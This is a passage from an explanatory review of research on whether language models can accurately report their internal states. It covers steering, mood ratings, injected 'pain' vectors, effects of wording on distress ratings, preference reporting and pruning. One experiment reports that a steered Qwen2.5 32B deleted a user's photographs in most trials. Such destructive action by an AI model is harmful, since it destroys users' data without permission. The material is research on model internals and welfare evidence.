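where P(i) is the probability of digit i, from 0 to 9. Suppose the probabilities shift as follows:

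| Digit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Weighted rating | 7.0 | 7.3 |

The most probable answer is 7 in both cases, so a user who sees only that digit would notice no change. Someone who sampled the answer many times and averaged the digits would detect the change, because the average approaches the weighted rating.

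The weighted ratings followed the probe scores. The table shows the rank correlation between the two, the share of the variation in ratings that the best-fitting rising curve explains (R²), and how much the rating changed from the strongest steering in one direction to the strongest in the other.

| Concept | Rank correlation | R² | Effect of steering (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 0.76 | 0.54 | 2.0 |
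| Wellbeing | 0.68 | 0.48 | 1.5 |
| Impulsivity | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| Focus | 0.40 | 0.12 | 3.2 |

Scores along random directions correlated with the ratings at only −0.11 to 0.17. In Llama 3.1 8B, R² reached 0.93 for interest and 0.90 for wellbeing but was near zero for focus and impulsivity. R² was 0.76 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.11 in Gemma 3 4B.

The correlations between probe scores and self-ratings do not alone show that a model reads its own state. A cheerful conversation could raise both, and an outside reader could give a similar rating from the text. Steering avoids this problem because the text stays fixed. But a vector for happiness might raise the model's rating of anyone's happiness, not just its own.

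### How the question changes the state

In a later version of the study, Martorell and Bianchi tested eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, using 100 conversations for each, and reached a much less favorable conclusion. After they removed the average change from turn to turn, the probe score of the previous reply had a significant positive relation to the rating in only 13 of 32 combinations of model and concept, where it explained 2.0 percent of the variation on average. A score taken after the question, at the token where the model's answer begins, had such a relation in 19 combinations and explained 13.6 percent.

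Asking a model about its state seems to change that state. A model's wellbeing score was on average 2.8 standard deviations lower at the start of its answer about how happy it was than at the start of its next ordinary reply. Asking it to rate the length of its last reply lowered the score by about the same amount, so the shift did not depend on asking about happiness. Over ten turns, the average wellbeing rating rose by 0.70 points while the probe score of the replies fell by 0.63 standard deviations.

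Steering still moved the ratings, by 2.1 points for wellbeing and by 0.9 to 1.0 for the other concepts. The ratings therefore depend on the steering direction, but they give little information about the model's position along it during the conversation.

The conversations, the probes and the statistics all changed between versions, so it is unclear why the first version found a stronger relation. The new probes corrected for individual activations with very large variance, which had distorted some directions in the Gemma models. The R² of 0.11 for Gemma may therefore be due to a poor probe rather than uninformative ratings. The later measurements also used 4-bit copies of every model without comparing them to the 16-bit originals, so they cannot show whether quantization changes mood ratings.

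### Injected pain

A request to rate happiness already includes the name of the state. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested whether models could name a state without that cue. The study used a direction, found by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, that separates descriptions of pain from matched descriptions of fear, sadness and painless sensations.

Ferrara added it to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B while they read a neutral task and wrote an answer. Ferrara then asked the models what had changed, with pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing as the options. Ferrara also tested both Qwen models with adapters that remove their trained denial of feelings.

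Steering changes the answer's text, and the model might infer its state from that text. Ferrara therefore asked the model about each transcript twice, once with the vector added again to the task and answer, and once without it. Only a difference between the two reports could come from the state itself.

The two smaller models never named pain in 35 of 36 combinations of model, wording and steering strength. In the remaining combination, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials with the vector and 3 without. Qwen2.5 32B never named it in 2,880 trials. Removing the denial of feelings did not help, and under one wording it made Qwen2.5 7B report a non-emotional pattern in 90 to 96 percent of trials, including the shams.

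The state was strong enough to detect just before the report, when a linear probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100 percent accuracy, compared with 58 to 77 percent when only the altered text was available. Steering also affected decisions. Qwen2.5 32B had to choose between a button that deletes a user's photographs and one that turns on a desk lamp. It never deleted the photographs in sham runs, but did so in 80.2 percent of trials with the pain direction, 29.2 percent with sadness and 22.5 percent with a random direction. When the alternative was a button that does nothing, pain and sadness had nearly the same effect (56.2 and 55.9 percent).

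"Pain" may be a poor name for this direction. When Llama completed "I feel:" under strong steering, all ten completions included words such as "guilty" or "worthless", and none included a word for physical pain. An option such as shame might have been a better description, but the list did not include one. The missing option would not explain why Qwen2.5 32B, without its adapter, reported in every trial that nothing had changed.

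The models might also have failed because Ferrara had stopped steering before they wrote the report. When Ferrara kept the vector active during the question and the report, at about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues used, the models named pain in at most 1.9 percent of trials. At two and a half times that strength, Llama named it in 37.8 percent. But it also found pain in 38.3 percent of neutral passages that Ferrara presented as someone else's writing. The vector had evidently affected all its judgments about emotion, so its reports of pain are not evidence that it was reporting its own state.

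### Training models to name injected states

Ferrara trained LoRA adapters to name injected states, including pain, on 80 tasks whose text was the same whichever state was injected. The models then named the state correctly on all 40 new tasks, so information about the state can reach the answer, though the training may have created that connection.

The ability hardly extended to other states. Ferrara trained more adapters on pain, fear, joy, a random direction and the topics ocean and bread, then tested them on sadness, anger, calm, music and another random direction. With the wording from training, Llama identified none of the new states, and Qwen2.5 7B identified each in at most 6 percent of trials. Qwen labelled sadness "pain" every time, and pain was the direction closest to sadness in its training. The adapter that Izawa and colleagues trained on bit widths failed in a similar way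 when the rounding method changed.

These failures may partly reflect the training labels, which never rewarded "sadness" as an answer. Qwen named anger correctly in 51 percent of trials under a first-person wording not used in training.

### States that appeared in reports

Ferrara found some sign of other states in the reports. The table shows examples at the highest steering strength. The control is the same transcript without the steering vector. For models steered while they answered, the control is their judgment of a neutral passage.

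| State | Model | Response | With the state | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | Llama 3.1 8B | Chose joy over sadness | 85.8% | 60.0% |
| Calm | Qwen2.5 7B | Chose calm over joy | 80.0% | 72.5% |
| Fear | Qwen2.5 7B, denial removed | Completed "Right now I feel" with fear | 24.2% | 0.0% |
| Fear | Qwen2.5 7B, steered while answering | Named fear | 37.2% | 7.5% |
| Sadness | Qwen2.5 32B, steered while answering | Named sadness | 43.9% | 28.3% |

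In Qwen2.5 7B, steering toward joy, calm, ocean or music also raised the probability of the matching label more than that of any other option, usually without changing the answer. With calm steering, the probability of the calm label rose most in up to 55 percent of trials, compared with the 9 percent expected by chance with eleven options. Steering toward anger had a smaller effect of this kind at one strength, and steering toward pain had none.

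Some of the positive results are probably due to chance. In the experiments with additional states and question formats, 22 of 441 comparisons favored the injected state, and chance alone would produce about 11. When models had to choose between two states, the vector significantly moved choices toward the injected one in 6 comparisons and away from it in 20.

### Changing the words and leaving the task alone

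Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, changed the wording around a task but not the task itself, whereas steering changes a model's state while the question stays the same. If a self-report tracks how the task is going, irrelevant wording should not affect it.

Four commercial models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason, and to rate their distress from 1 to 7 with each action. In some runs they could use a tool, meant for moments of strain, that supposedly reset their "internal processing state" but only returned a message that the system was back to baseline. In other runs they had a tool that reported the system's status. None of the 200 runs succeeded.

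After the models used the reset tool, their distress ratings fell by 1.17 points on average. Szeider also tested the tool's description and reply separately. The table shows the average change in rating.

| Model | Reset tool | Status tool | Soothing description only | Soothing reply only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | −0.49 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | −1.14 | −0.90 |
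| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −1.65 | −1.61 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −1.59 | −0.63 |

The reset tool's description alone was enough to produce most or all of the fall in ratings, though timing could still explain part of it. The description invited models to use the tool when they noticed strain, so they may have used it when their ratings were unusually high and likely to fall anyway. The status tool only partly controls for this, because its description did not mention strain.

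This objection applies less to ratings over whole sessions. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings rose by 0.65 points from early to late in the session when it had the reset tool and by 1.60 when it had the status tool. Grok 4's ratings also rose less with the reset tool, but about a third of its actions were resets, so it had fewer rejections to react to.

Szeider gives two possible interpretations. The models may have written what fitted a story about relief while their internal state stayed the same, which would make the reports unfaithful. Or the description may have changed their internal state, which they then reported faithfully. Similarly, a patient who feels less pain after taking a sugar pill reports the pain accurately, because expecting relief has reduced it.

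A lower distress rating while a task is still failing is not necessarily wrong, since people can also calm down before they solve a problem. In a further condition, Szeider told the models to rate only their progress and to treat the soothing language as cosmetic. Ratings in Gemini and Grok still fell significantly after a reset, although nothing had progressed, so these ratings were wrong whether or not the models had calmed down. Claude stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a clear result.

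An experiment on an open-weight model could help distinguish the two interpretations. Researchers would measure the model's activation along a distress direction before and after the reset, then use steering to hold it at its earlier value while the model gives its rating. If the rating no longer fell, the fall would depend on a change in the model's state. If it still fell, the words would be affecting the report by another route, though a single direction might not capture the whole state.

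### Why the studies reach different results

Steering changed models' mood ratings but not their reports of pain. Both studies included Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, so differences between models do not explain this. The form of the answer explains part of it, because a weighted rating can register a change too small to make a model name a state. Ferrara's probability measurements support this, since they showed signs of joy and calm even though the answers often stayed the same. They showed no such sign of pain, however, so the form of the answer does not fully explain the difference.

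The controls also differ. Ferrara counted a report of pain as evidence only if the steered model named pain more often for itself than for a neutral passage. In their steering test, Martorell and Bianchi did not subtract the vector's effect on judgments about others, so a general bias toward happy or sad judgments could explain some of the change in mood ratings.

Researchers could address both differences in one experiment by injecting pain into Llama 3.1 8B and asking for two weighted ratings from 0 to 9, one of its own pain and one of the pain expressed in a neutral passage. If only the rating of its own pain rose, the earlier failure would have come from asking the model to choose a label. If both rose equally, the ratings would show only a general effect on judgments about pain.

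Szeider's results show that wording can change a distress rating without any steering. They come from larger models whose activations were not available, so they cannot establish whether the ratings tracked an internal state.

### Self-reports as evidence about welfare

Some AI developers have begun to study whether their models could have interests that matter morally, and a model's own reports are the easiest evidence to collect. For the models and states tested so far, these reports are weak evidence of whether a state is present. A model may report nothing unusual while a strongly active pain direction affects its choices, or report feeling calmer because of a phrase in a tool's description.

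The reports have some value, since steering does change mood ratings. If a model's rating changes while the text stays the same, researchers have reason to examine its activations. Before interpreting this as a change in mood, they should check whether the model's ratings of other people's moods also change, and whether irrelevant soothing words have the same effect.

Even a report that passed these checks would show only that the model had described a functional state, one defined by its causes and effects in the network. Ferrara's trained models named injected pain perfectly and the untrained models failed to name it, but neither result helps show whether the models felt it. Whether such a state involves any feeling depends on which theory of consciousness is right, and better self-reports alone cannot settle that.

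## How internal information reaches a self-report

Probes have found bit widths, disturbed sentences and a pain direction in the activations of models that did not report them. Researchers need models that behave alike but differ in their reports to find out how a model that reports such information differs from one that doesn't. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) comes close to this with one model saved at two points in its training. Both versions make good choices for fictional characters, but only the later one can accurately report what its choices depend on.

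### Learning preferences without stating them

The researchers gave each of 100 characters hidden preferences about one kind of object, such as hotels or washing machines. The preferences were weights on five of the object's attributes. A program drew the weights at random between −100 and 100, then rescaled them so that the largest absolute value was 100. Because the weights were random, they couldn't be inferred from common sense.

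The value of an object to a character is

U(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ)/(maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where pᵢ is the weight of attribute i, xᵢ is the object's value on that attribute, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of the attribute's range. In training, the model sees two objects and learns to pick the one with the higher value. The training text never mentions the weights.

In this example, a character called Prometheus has to choose between two hotels. The hotels in the table come from the paper's sample prompt, but the weights and the ranges (7 miles, 300 square feet, 3 stars, 30 decibels and 20 years) are invented.

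| Attribute | Weight | Hotel A | Hotel B | (A − B) ÷ range | Effect on A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to center | −20 | 2.8 miles | 4.9 miles | −0.30 | +6 |
| Room size | 40 | 458 sq ft | 428 sq ft | +0.10 | +4 |
| Guest rating | 30 | 4.0 stars | 3.1 stars | +0.30 | +9 |
| Noise | 100 | 37 dB | 46 dB | −0.30 | −30 |
| Age of building | −60 | 0 years | 2 years | −0.10 | +6 |

The effects add up to −5, so the right answer is hotel B. Most travelers would prefer hotel A on every attribute, but this Prometheus strongly prefers noise.

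In a separate conversation, the researchers ask the model how heavily it weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. Its earlier choices don't appear there, so it can't infer the weights from them. The researchers average its answers over 24 prompts. They also fit a logistic regression to its choices to estimate the weights it acts on.

*Choice performance* is the correlation between the weights the model acts on and the ones it was meant to learn. *Report accuracy* is the correlation between the weights it states and the ones it acts on. Suppose the model acts on exactly the weights in the table. If it states −10, 50, 20, 90 and −50, its report accuracy is 0.99. If it instead states weights an ordinary traveler might have, such as −60, 40, 100, −80 and −30, its report accuracy is 0.01.

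### Good choices before good reports

Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on these choices with a LoRA adapter and compared two saved versions, or checkpoints.

| Training step | Choice performance | Report accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The training examples contained no requests for reports, so the reports improved through practice at choosing. The two versions' choices differ slightly, but this can't explain the poor reports at step 1,000. If that version's reports had matched the intended weights exactly, their accuracy would have been 0.82, the same as its choice performance.

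Smaller Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, also reached a choice performance of about 0.9 after training, but their reports did not become accurate. Before training, all but the smallest had reported better than chance, probably because common sense shaped both their choices and their reports. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had negative report accuracy after training, which Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain.

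The early version reported poorly when it had to answer immediately, but when the researchers let the model reason in writing first, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. This was a single run, but it suggests that the early version had the information and could not use it in an immediate answer. Written reasoning may give the model another way to produce an accurate report, for instance by working through imaginary choices and describing the pattern.

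The model may be reporting facts about Prometheus, as it might about Spider-Man, rather than about itself. If the reports used the same stored knowledge as the choices, they would still be grounded, but they would not show that the model monitors its own decisions.

### Where the preferences sit in the network

A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If the preferences enter the residual stream late, they can still influence the choice between "A" and "B", but the layers that prepare a description may already have run.

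To find which layers hold the preferences, Atkinson and colleagues switched off the adapter in more and more of the 64 layers, starting from the first layer or from the last. The later checkpoint's choices and reports responded five to six layers earlier than the early checkpoint's. They suggest that accurate reports appear once the preferences are in layers early enough for the model's existing language mechanisms to use them.

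They tested this more directly by controlling where Qwen3-14B could store the preferences. When they trained all 40 layers, the model chose well but reported its preferences badly. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, it reported them much more accurately and still reached a choice performance of at least 0.75. Training fewer layers also means training fewer weights, which could have explained the improvement, so they also tried training only later layers. Report accuracy was then around zero or negative, so the location of the trained layers matters, not just the number of trainable weights.

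The link between early storage and accurate reports also appeared in Gemma 4 31B, although the delay did not. In its training runs, report accuracy either rose together with choice performance or stayed low.

Two other studies suggest that a signal's location affects whether a model can report it. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, the reports mostly stayed the same when a signal was changed directly, but they responded somewhat when the signal was in an early layer, at tokens near the question. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) examined which of its internal representations a model can put into words. They found the reportable content in a band of intermediate layers, according to Dehaene and Naccache (2026) in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

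A language model's architecture alone can carry information to later tokens, without any mechanism for reporting it. Rubin and colleagues tested OLMo 3 32B with random weights, before any training. A probe picked out the altered sentence 37.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent for guessing. In other untrained networks, a trace of a strong injection was still detectable 256 tokens after the end of the list of sentences.

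### Attribution patching

If accurate reports draw on the same stored preferences as choices, the two tasks should depend on the same parts of the adapter. *Activation patching* measures how much a part matters by copying its activations from one run into another and recording how the output changes. This requires a separate run for every part. Nanda proposed a faster approximation in *Attribution Patching*. It multiplies the change in each part's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to a small change in that activation.

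The approximation fails when the output does not change linearly with the activation. Suppose a part's activation a rises from 0 to 1 and the output is a². The true change in output is 1, but the gradient is 0 at the start and 2 at the end, so an estimate from a single gradient could be 0 or 2. Atkinson and colleagues reduced the error by averaging the gradient at seven points between "adapter off" and "adapter on", which in this example gives the correct answer of 1. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways that attribution patching overlooks parts that matter.

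The method scores every row of the adapter's weights twice, once for choosing and once for reporting, and compares the two lists of scores by cosine similarity, as CC-SHAP does with input words. Nobody has to read the report to make this comparison, so the method could in principle work on reports that people can't check or understand.

### Thirty-two matched pairs

To compare many models, Atkinson and colleagues froze the early and late checkpoints and trained a small new adapter on top of each. The two adapters in each pair started with the same weights and learned the same new character from the same data. They kept 32 pairs in which both models scored at least 0.9 on choice performance, but report accuracy was below 0.3 on the early checkpoint and above 0.9 on the late one. Choice performance was therefore more closely matched within these pairs than between the original two checkpoints.

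The average similarity between choosing and reporting was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones (95 percent confidence interval for the difference, 0.16 to 0.36). In the accurate models, the adapter mattered most at layer 38 for both tasks. In the inaccurate models, it mattered most at layer 38 for reporting but at layer 49 for choosing. This fits the explanation that the preferences formed at too late a layer for the report to use them.

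Because these scores are estimates, the researchers also tested the overlap by intervening on the adapter. They ranked its weight matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones, and measured how much of the adapter's effect returned on the other task. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the effect.

The similarity score can't reliably classify an individual model. Scores varied widely among the accurate models, with a standard deviation of 0.26, compared with 0.10 among the inaccurate ones. If scores in both groups were normally distributed, an accurate model would outscore an inaccurate one in about 82 percent of random pairings. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with low similarity might have learned its reports separately from its choices, which would be causal bypassing.

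The estimated gap also depended on how many points along the path the approximation used. It was 0.10 with three points, 0.31 with four and 0.26 with seven. Dropping the selection rules made less difference. The gap was 0.21 for ten randomly chosen pairs.

A more serious problem is that every accurate model was built on the late checkpoint and every inaccurate one on the early checkpoint, so anything else that changed between steps 1,000 and 3,000 could have affected the similarity scores. Comparing characters within one checkpoint avoids this problem. Across the 100 characters at step 1,000, similarity and report accuracy correlated at only 0.197, so similarity accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in accuracy.

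The study covers adapters, not whole models, and only two model families. The preferences in it are simple weighted sums of five attributes, which are much easier to state than the reasons behind most decisions. It is still the closest test of what happens to reports when internals differ but behavior stays nearly the same. But the internal difference came from training, and nobody has repeated the comparison with compression.

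### A default answer of "no"

Reporting a sudden change to the activations seems to involve different mechanisms from reporting a stored preference. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B answers when asked whether it detects an injected thought. They replaced the output of one component at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of one MLP layer, about 70 percent of the way through the network, had the largest effect, cutting the detection rate from 39.0 to 24.2 percent. Replacing the output of any single attention layer had little effect.

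They then examined the MLP layers with *transcoders*, separately trained networks that approximate a layer as a large collection of features. Two kinds of feature stood out:

- *Evidence carriers* become more active as an injection gets stronger, and each responds to particular directions. They are most common just after the injected layer and number in the hundreds of thousands.
- *Gates* sit in later layers and push the answer toward "no". They are most active when nothing has been injected.

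The evidence carriers suppress the gates. When the researchers switched off the carriers that feed the most important gate, its activity roughly doubled. The model therefore answers "no" by default, and an injection leads to a "yes" by turning that default off.

Setting the gates to their activity from uninjected runs reduced detection from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. The model still had much of the information. When the researchers started its answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, it named the right concept 46.2 percent of the time, down from 57.7 percent before they changed the gates. Copying the gates' activity from injected runs into uninjected ones produced false reports in up to 25.1 percent of trials. Switching off the features that most strongly promote "yes" made no meaningful difference, which is evidence against a simple drift toward "yes".

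This pattern was much weaker in the base model, which reported an injection about equally often whether or not one had occurred. In OLMo 3.1 32B, reliable detection appeared only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. That training may have taught the model to answer "no" by default unless there is a real disturbance.

A constant change to the network can also affect how readily a model reports an internal event without changing the event itself. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector to improve detection and added it at one layer in every run. On concepts not used in training, it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points without any false alarms. The average error from rounding is also a constant change, but it is unlikely to improve detection like this by chance.

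### Whether to report and what to report

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, studied attention heads instead of transcoder features, because a transcoder only approximates the original network. They listed ten words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the altered word or answer "none", and only its first token counted. Three models each found the right word in an average of 44 to 66 percent of injected runs, while guessing among the words would succeed in 10 percent. These figures come from concepts selected because the models located them well.

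Changing 32 heads in the middle layers mainly affected whether the model reported a position at all, so Zou and colleagues call these *gate heads*. Changing one or two *router heads* in a later layer mainly affected which position it reported. The table shows how often the models answered "none" when there was an injection. "Reset" means the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection.

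| Heads reset | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Router heads | 49.3% | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| Gate heads | 76.3% | 53.9% | 73.7% |
| Both | 83.4% | 61.4% | 79.4% |

In the third row, the router heads still carried information about an injected position, yet the models mostly answered "none". In another test, the gate heads' outputs came from an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' word in 38 to 40 percent of trials and the gate heads' word in 3 to 5 percent. A model's internals can therefore contain the details of a report that the model doesn't give.

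The two studies seem to disagree about attention, possibly because their tasks differ. Zou and colleagues altered one word in a list, so attention had to carry the information from that word to the answer. Macar and colleagues followed Lindsey's procedure, in which the injection continues into the reply, so the altered activations are present where the model answers. They also replaced attention layers one at a time, which could miss the role of heads that can substitute for one another. Both studies nevertheless found that detecting a change is separate from expressing it.

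How strongly the gate heads responded to a change in their inputs mattered more than the size of the change. Zou and colleagues compared concepts that the models located well with ones they located badly. For the well-located concepts, the main change that the injection made to the heads' inputs was only 1.08 to 1.22 times larger, but the heads' response along the direction of that change was 1.20 to 1.80 times larger. Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors hardly ever led to a correct report.

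The same heads may not respond to compression, since rounding errors probably resemble random vectors more than concepts. However, Fornasiere and colleagues found that other models could report random noise applied across all layers.

### A hypothesis about pruning

If answering and self-reporting depend partly on different components, pruning could damage a model's self-reports without damaging its answers. No published study appears to have tested this hypothesis.

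Pruning could plausibly remove parts of a model that self-reports depend on, because engineers choose what to prune by its effect on ordinary text or benchmarks, which rarely contain questions about the model's internal state. Tropeano and colleagues, for example, scored each attention layer by 1 minus the cosine similarity between its input and output on eight passages of web text, and removed the lowest-scoring layers first. A layer that adds a vector one tenth as long as its input and at right angles to it would score only about 0.005, making it an early candidate for removal even if self-reports depended on what it adds.

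Another ability, reciting memorized text, has already disappeared in this way. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed the attention heads of GPT-2 XL that were redundant for predicting Wikipedia text. They counted how many memorized passages the model could still continue word for word for 32 tokens.

| Version | Heads left | Perplexity | Passages reproduced |
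|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,200 | 10.08 | 5,540 |
| Redundant heads removed | 471 | 9.16 | 473 |
| Random heads removed | 471 | 146.82 | 330 |

The pruned model predicted Wikipedia text slightly better than the original but lost more than 90 percent of the memorized passages. Removing the same number of heads at random instead destroyed both abilities.

Self-reports may be less fragile than memorized passages. A passage counts as lost if even one of its 32 tokens changes. If each token had an independent 7 percent chance of changing, about 10 percent of passages would stay intact. A yes-or-no report depends on a single token, so the same damage would affect it far less.

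The results of Atkinson and colleagues make the prediction more specific. If a model uses much of the same machinery to choose and to report, pruning that preserves its choices should often preserve its reports too. Among models that report accurately, those with low similarity scores should therefore lose the most accuracy in their reports when pruned.

For reports of injected thoughts, the prediction is about how well the model can tell altered runs from unaltered ones, not how often it says "yes". Removing evidence carriers would leave the gates active, so the model would keep answering "no". Removing the gates could eliminate the default "no" and produce false alarms. Both would push the AUROC toward 0.5, so researchers would need sham runs to recognize the damage.

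The later checkpoint of Qwen3-32B would be a good place to start. Researchers could make two pruned copies of it with the same choice performance. They would choose which heads to prune in the first copy by the heads' effect on choices alone, and in the second by their effect on both choices and reports. If the hypothesis is right, the first copy should report much less accurately than the second. The following measurements would help explain such a difference.

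| Measurement | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Choice performance and the share of choices that flip | Did the answers survive? |
| Report accuracy | Did the reports get worse? |
| A linear probe for the five weights | Is the information still in the activations? |
| Repeating five weights given in the prompt | Can the model still write such an answer? |
| Restoring the removed heads' outputs only while the model reports | Did losing these heads cause the failure? |

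The clearest support for the hypothesis would be a copy that chooses well, passes the probe and correctly repeats weights it is given, but misstates its own weights until the researchers restore the missing heads. If the copy also failed the probe, the preferences themselves might be damaged. If reports and choices got worse together no matter how the researchers selected the heads to remove, the hypothesis would probably be wrong for this task.

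Finding no change in a small model's self-reports after pruning would be less conclusive. Gupta and colleagues found that small networks repair more of the damage to their attention heads than large ones do, so a path from internal information to self-report that survives pruning in a small model might still fail in a larger one.
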